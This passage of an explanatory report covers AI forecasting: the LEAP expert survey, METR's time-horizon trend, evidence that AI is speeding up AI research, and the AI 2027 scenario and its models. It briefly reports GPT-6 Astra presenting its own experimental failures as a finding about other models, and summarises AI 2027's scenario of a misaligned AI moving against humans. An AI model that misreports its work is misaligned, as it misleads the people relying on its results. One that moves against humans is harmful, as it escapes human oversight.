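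In late 2025, Murphy and colleagues concluded that superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. The Wave 8 answers fit that conclusion less well, because superforecasters gave an earlier year for AGI than experts did. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while experts said 2030 and the public said 2037.

A forecast of Level 8 doesn't rule out superhuman AI by 2040, because capable systems may take years to change society. The Wave 10 answers suggest that many experts think this way. The institute asked them to suppose rapid AI progress, which it describes as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance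 of growth of 10% or more.

The scale also measures the size of the effect, not whether it is good. On a separate question, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

### The corrected figure of 23%

Many readers, and probably some panellists, misunderstood the question behind the panel's most widely repeated early result. In its first survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI would be a useful assistant but would not transform society. In the rapid one, it would outcompete any human software engineer, write novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, finish years of research within weeks and find new cures for cancer on its own.

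The institute then asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030 as the closest match to what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario.

A share of votes is not a probability. A critic's comment on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, compares the question to an election: someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think victory far more than 55% likely. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through what the difference does to the numbers. In a simplified version of that example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens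 and, because people make mistakes, 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The best estimate of the share is then:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

So an expert who believed in a 23% chance of rapid progress should have answered 35%. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an expert who answered 23% would believe in only about a 5% chance. If the expert instead expected 70% of the panel to choose "rapid" when rapid progress happened and 5% to choose it when it didn't, an answer of 23% would imply a chance of about 28%. Nobody can recover the experts' probabilities without knowing how reliable they thought the panel would be.

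Probably few panellists did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and the text did not repeat the question at the end. titotal reports that one superforecaster, David Mathers, admitted to misreading it. If most panellists made the same mistake and gave their own probability, 23% may be close to what they believed, but we can't tell from the answers alone.

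Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, first noticed the problem, and titotal raised it with the institute. The institute corrected both the paper and the announcement within a month of publication. In the corrected versions, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute asked the question this way because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, which would make a direct forecast hard to score, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, one of the paper's authors, also told titotal that the mistake had no large effect on the report, because several pieces of evidence support each of its five main findings. titotal accepts that the rest of the report stands, but considers this one of the few questions about AI progress as a whole. titotal would have asked for the probability directly,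 alongside a question that the institute could score. This would have taken panellists a little more time and avoided the dispute.

Bouchard raised a separate objection that the new wording doesn't address. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario still had to predict votes for the three options, and calling so much progress "slow" may have encouraged higher answers.

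The AGI forecast from Wave 8 is less prone to these problems. It also depends on what the panel will later believe, but the institute asked for the probability of a majority rather than the size of the vote. A panellist's answer could still differ from their own view of AGI if they expected other panellists to recognise it too early or too late.

The institute's summaries have drawn at least one other complaint. Good Judgment, the company that supplies the superforecasters, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to a blog post about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, arguing that the full report is more nuanced. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it promotes human superforecasters working with AI.

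### Does the average expert disagree with the companies?

Before the correction, Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated the institute's own mistake, reporting that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening". It also wrongly treated rapid progress, AGI and superintelligence as nearly the same thing. An AI that outcompetes every software engineer and writes prize-winning novels would be superhuman at much cognitive work, but not necessarily at virtually all of it, as a superintelligence would be.

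The companies' forecasts also differ. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Elon Musk said it was practically certain that AI would be smarter than all humans combined by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. Most of that period falls after 2030, so a low forecast for rapid progress by 2030 hardly contradicts him. Mark Zuckerberg said superintelligence was "in sight", the phrase used in the headline, but gave no date that the panel's forecasts could contradict. Murphy and colleagues caution that the leaders' claims and the panel's questions are not directly comparable.

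There is still good evidence that most experts on the panel expected slower progress than Amodei and Musk did. The median expert predicted that US white-collar employment would grow by 2% by the end of 2030, which is hard to reconcile with AI that outperforms almost everyone at almost everything, unless companies are very slow to use it. The AGI forecast from Wave 8, published about half a year after Gizmodo's article, is more direct evidence, because experts who give AGI at most a one-in-four chance before 2039 don't expect it by 2027.

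The contrast between "Big Tech" and "the average expert" is less well supported. Of the panel's 76 industry experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. According to *Introducing LEAP*, industry staff, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. The panel has too few employees of the leading companies to represent their colleagues' views, but the data suggest a gap between a few company heads and most specialists, including some of their own employees. A more accurate headline would have been that most experts expect AGI this century but doubt that it will arrive this decade.

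## METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete

People who expect superhuman AI within a few years often rely more on a measured trend than on surveys. Since March 2025 the evaluation organisation METR has published estimates of how long a software task AI can complete, and that length has grown exponentially. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople reposting the graph of these results, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much human knowledge work. The AI Futures Project, which uses the trend in its forecasting model, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

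### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to relate to real-world ability. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The length describes how hard the task is, not how long the AI runs. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

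METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, and estimates the length where it has no reliable timings. The AI then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. In simplified form:

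p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β (beta) sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Suppose h is 27 hours and β is 1, a value invented for convenience. The 80% horizon is then h/4, or 6 hours 45 minutes, and the 99% horizon is h/99, or about 16 minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not a 99% one, because measuring that would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result.

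A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

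The human times are less exact than they look. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours, and it might take someone who already knew the project much less. The times also leave out people who tried and failed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that including those failures would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore more reliable for estimating the horizon's growth rate than its length, unless METR used stronger testers for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

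### How fast the horizon has grown

In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with a larger set of tasks, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time depends on which models and tasks METR includes:

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original set | About 7 months |
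| Since 2023 | January 2026 set | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 set | 89 days, or 2.9 months |
| November 2026 update | New, harder tasks | About 3.6 months |

The January task set soon became too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

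METR responded by adding much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. As a rough check, going from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's estimate, but the one-hour and 27-hour horizons come from different sets of tasks.

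A doubling time of 3.6 months means the horizon grows about tenfold each year. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* had already noted this rate after the January update, up from about threefold a year before 2024. It also predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, but they can't keep up that pace once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of their spending. The November estimate shows no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

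Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models progressed through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so trends that start in 2023 may make their progress look faster than it was. This is less of a problem for measuring growth since early 2025, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length above 30 minutes.

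### Extending the trend to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, or about 74 times the 27-hour horizon. AI would therefore need about 6.2 more doublings to reach a horizon of one working year. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that would take 22 months, until autumn 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every 7 months, it would take 43 months, until mid-2030.

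Higher reliability pushes these dates back. With the invented curve above, an 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon is 6.6 doublings behind:

| Success rate on a 2,000-hour task | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 80% | 8.2 | Spring 2029 | Late summer 2031 |
| 99% | 12.8 | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2034 |

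The 27 hours and the 3.6 months are measurements, though uncertain ones. Every date in the table is an extrapolation.

The forecast date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the true horizon today were 2.3 times longer or shorter than 27 hours, the date of autumn 2028 would move by only about four months, while lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months would delay it by 21 months. The target also matters less than one might expect. Even with the 7-month doubling time, AI would reach a 99% success rate on a task as long as a 40-year career, about 80,000 hours, in 2037.

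If AI's time horizon keeps growing exponentially, it will reach almost any target before 2040. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that speeds up towards infinity. It rejected a curve that levels off because it had seen no evidence of a slowdown. But the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so the good fit so far doesn't rule out a later slowdown. METR would also struggle to confirm a one-year horizon with its present method, because it would have to pay people to spend a year on each task.

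### What a longer horizon leaves out

METR can't say what horizon would count as superhuman, because there is no agreed rule. It defines a task as a coherent piece of work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one 1,000-hour task. A horizon of 2,000 hours may be more than AI needs for the many jobs that consist largely of shorter tasks, but too short for jobs that depend on years of experience with the same colleagues and clients.

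METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some field were a hundredth of that in software, the field would be about two years behind at 3.6 months per doubling, or almost four at 7 months. Because none of this covers physical work, the trend is more relevant to the AI Futures Project's milestones, which exclude physical tasks, than to HLMI.

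Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, which real work often lacks. AI agents did worse on messier tasks in the original research, and much worse in a later study when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in the November update, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning may explain much of the gap between these tasks and automatically scored ones, since it works best when a computer can check the answer. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at hard-to-score tasks, but the 27-hour horizon doesn't apply to those tasks.

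In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Naam compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. Extrapolating the trend to September 2026 gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

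This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from scores on a general capability index, not measured by METR. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as requested, and if these made up a fifth of all tasks, even a perfect AI would barely reach an 80% success rate. Naam discusses both objections, but they would have to account for a more than hundredfold difference for the internal figures to match the extrapolated one.

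### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The dates above are based on a constant doubling time. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time could shrink and the dates would be earlier.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

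The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

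The cause of the acceleration is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR's judgement about much of the rest.

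Unreleased models make a large difference to that trend. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in pace.

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. This summary leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which matters because models do worst on poorly specified ones. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

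METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment that supports the idea that newer models help researchers more. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the benchmark trend, but the pilot covered only one narrow coding task, and researchers also have to choose questions and wait for experiments to finish.

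Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if this acceleration compounds, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and wrote in a personal capacity. The forecast has far less support than the measurement behind it. A doubling of research speed over one year doesn't show whether the next doubling will be easier or harder, and METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck covers only the coming year.

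Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a rate. On 10 November 2026 it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, mainly because of what it expected from future models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

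In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures the errors in its predictions. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of this loss, measured on its own computer code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is surprising because under standard scaling laws each further reduction takes a larger increase in computing power, so progress should have slowed.

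Better data or human ideas could produce the same fall in loss as research by AI, so the measurement alone doesn't establish the cause. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing seven times faster, since nobody has a fixed rule for converting one into the other. OpenAI's statement that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027 is a forecast, not an observed result.

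Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

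A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in its recent gains. Perhaps the situation changed within weeks, or perhaps AI helps a great deal without raising the overall rate of progress above its old trend, since progress also depends on computing power and staff. Google's report shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without measurably faster progress, so the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of acceleration.

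### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch's index. Because models with similar index scores can differ this much on real work, the index is an uncertain guide to how soon AI could do a researcher's job. METR's estimate for Anthropic relies on a version of that index.

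The tasks include graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes an earlier round in October, explains that the percentage is the share of an employee's grading criteria that the AI's work satisfies. Epoch could safely hand over a task only at a score of 100%. A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automation, because models may satisfy the easy criteria first.

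One failure in that round involved the kind of judgement AI research depends on. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, when the fault was in its own experiment. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and chose their own output over better work by people.

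A pass mark of 100% can also hide rapid progress. The best average score in October was 65%, so Fable 5.2's result was a large improvement within weeks, if the two rounds are comparable. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

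## AI 2027 and the forecasts of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project uses measurements of current AI capabilities, such as METR's, to estimate dates for superhuman AI. The group became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superintelligence. It has since built a new forecasting model and revised its dates several times.

### What the scenario depicted

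*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which stays 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals. In mid-2025 companies sell AI assistants that are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain then builds the largest data centres in the world, and by early 2026 AI is automating much of its coding. In mid-2026 the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and makes computing power a priority. During 2027 AI takes over AI research, and OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within the year.

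In one ending of the story the race continues, and in the other developers slow down. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, summarises the possible outcomes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. An AI with goals its developers did not intend could move against humans as early as 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. If the developers do get its goals right, power passes by default to a small group of technology executives and US officials.

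The authors' modal forecast was 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalls in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when the group began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland's was 2031 for AGI, which the group now equates with TED-AI. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it runs faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team considered plausible.

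The way the group wrote the story may also have made its timeline fast. They wrote it a few months at a time until they reached an ending. Suppose a project has ten stages, each most likely to take two months but taking three on average, because delays can be long. A story that gives every stage its most likely length ends after 20 months, although the average project would take 30. Each step can be plausible while the whole sequence is too quick. The group tested its work in about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, but reviewers can more easily spot implausible steps than add delays nobody can foresee.

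### titotal's critique of the original model

The group published a forecasting model alongside the scenario. One version extended METR's time-horizon trend, and another estimated how long AI would take to get from high benchmark scores to real software work. Their median forecasts for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, were 2027 and 2028.

In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later explained the error in the LEAP survey, published a long critique of this model. One of the main objections was to an assumption about accelerating growth. In many of the simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the time needed for n doublings is:

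5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. The total never exceeds 50 months, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite. AI that was about a thousand times less capable at the start would need ten more doublings, but this would delay the result by only 11 months, compared with 50 if the doubling time were constant. titotal concluded that the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last largely determined the answer, whatever AI could do at the time, and that the forecasters had too little evidence for it. titotal also objected to people treating such a model as rigorous research.

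The AI Futures Project argued that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete would accelerate. Someone who can complete a one-year project probably needs few new skills to complete a two-year one, and an AI that could do everything people can would have no maximum task length. This is a good reason to expect the trend to steepen eventually, but it doesn't show when or by how much, and the forecast depends on both. Lifland accepted several of titotal's specific criticisms, and the group corrected the model. According to the AI Futures Project, those corrections were one reason Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025.

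At publication, the model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland's own median was 2030, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. In August 2026, Lifland judged that 2030 had been the better estimate.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced its original model with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole path from today's systems to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project reported that the new model predicted full coding automation 3 to 5 years later than the old one, in large part because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation.

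The model runs on "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in software that make the same power go further. It has three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** AI does a growing share of the programming in AI research, which speeds up experiments. The stage ends with the Automated Coder.
2. **Automating research judgement.** AI gets better at choosing which experiments to run and at learning from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher.
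3. **Rapid self-improvement.** AI researchers build better AI researchers, and the model estimates the time to TED-AI and then superintelligence.

The length of the last stage depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if it does and slows down if it doesn't. Nobody has observed AI doing research without people, so the model's inputs for this stage involve more guesswork than those for coding. In August 2026 the group added the time needed to train a new AI system before it can benefit from better software, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

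### Three ways of dating the Automated Coder

In the December version, the forecasters predicted when the Automated Coder would arrive by estimating when METR's time horizon would be long enough. They had to guess what length was enough. Kokotajlo first required an 80% time horizon of three years, then reduced this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The forecasters also had to decide whether the trend would accelerate, an issue titotal had raised about the earlier model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the parameter for this could move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model doesn't use time horizons, and it predicts that nearly all AI research and development will be automated in about 2032.

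In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two more methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. The other uses revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They guess how much revenue the leading company would have by the time it had an Automated Coder, and the model estimates when revenue will reach that level. They give uplift the most weight because they find it easier to estimate the speed-up an Automated Coder would provide than the time horizon or revenue that would go with it.

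The simplest version of the uplift method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present speed-up of 2x, a speed-up of 20x for the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. The doubling time applies to the speed-up minus 1, since a speed-up of 1x means AI makes no difference.

- The excess over 1 is now 2 − 1 = 1.
- It has to reach 20 − 1 = 19.
- The number of doublings needed is log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25.
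- At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, until May 2028.

Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's numbers | Doublings | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 months | February 2029 |
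| Present speed-up of 4x | 2.7 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months | April 2030 |
| Required speed-up of 32x | 5.0 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The required speed-up is the most speculative of the three numbers, but it matters least. Researchers disagree widely about today's speed-up, which matters a great deal. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value.

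The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. The figure from Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months to correct for an unusually strong model at the end of the period. But the 1.25x was the median answer from a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the rise could reflect differences between the surveys. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

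A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post questioned whether any speed-up shows that a company could dismiss its programmers. If AI did 95% of the programming instantly and people did the other 5%, coding would be 20 times faster, but nothing would get finished without the people. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking on more of the work and will eventually do all of it, so the speed-up is a reasonable proxy. The full model rests on a similar assumption, that the share of coding tasks AI can do rises until it covers all of them. If the last few per cent are much harder than the rest, the method will give dates that are too early.

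The full model gives an earlier date for the Automated Coder than the simple calculation does, partly because AI's help with research shortens the doubling time. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some reassurance, but the methods are not independent, because the same people chose the numbers for all three and each method uses the same forecast of effective compute to turn a required level of ability into a date. The authors acknowledge that they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing its inputs.

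### How the dates have moved

The group's medians moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
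| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the April change mostly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's August median for TED-AI was November 2028, according to a reader's comment on that month's post. That put it back within a few months of his median when *AI 2027* came out.

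The changes are much larger over a longer period. Kokotajlo's implied median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and it had fallen to 2030 by the end of that year. It has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 since. Lifland's median was 2060 as recently as 2021. A forecaster whose median has moved by decades could reasonably expect it to move again, which is a reason to pay attention to the forecast's whole range.

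The August ranges for the Automated Coder differ far more than the medians:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's forecast is the easiest to prove wrong because he gives only a 10% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after April 2030. Lifland gives a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070. He adds time to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, who first published his own forecast in August, thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

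All three forecasters use the same model and discuss the evidence with one another, yet their forecasts have not converged. When a reader pointed this out in the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the forecasters said it was "increasingly causing me angst". The AI Futures Project says one of the most important differences between their Automated Coder forecasts is the present doubling time, because Lifland gives more weight to the possibility that recent fast growth will slow.

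Since August the forecasts have also been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Before then, the group's supplementary material implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. Part of the change in the forecasts between April and August could therefore come from clarifying this condition. The condition also makes a missed date harder to judge, because people may disagree about whether, for example, a delay to new data centres counts as a departure from the fastest feasible path.

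### The November 2026 update

The group revised its forecast dates again on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. In August, the chance of so large an effect by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. He had also given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All the forecasters now think one will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

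They reach these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The group also kept only the runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May.

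The February date deserves the least trust. If the model gave an event less than a 4% chance, the runs in which it happened are unusual and may be unrealistic in other ways. Lifland and colleagues say they have not established why the model was wrong. Much of their evidence also comes from Anthropic, so errors in that company's data would affect several of the estimates at once. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier.

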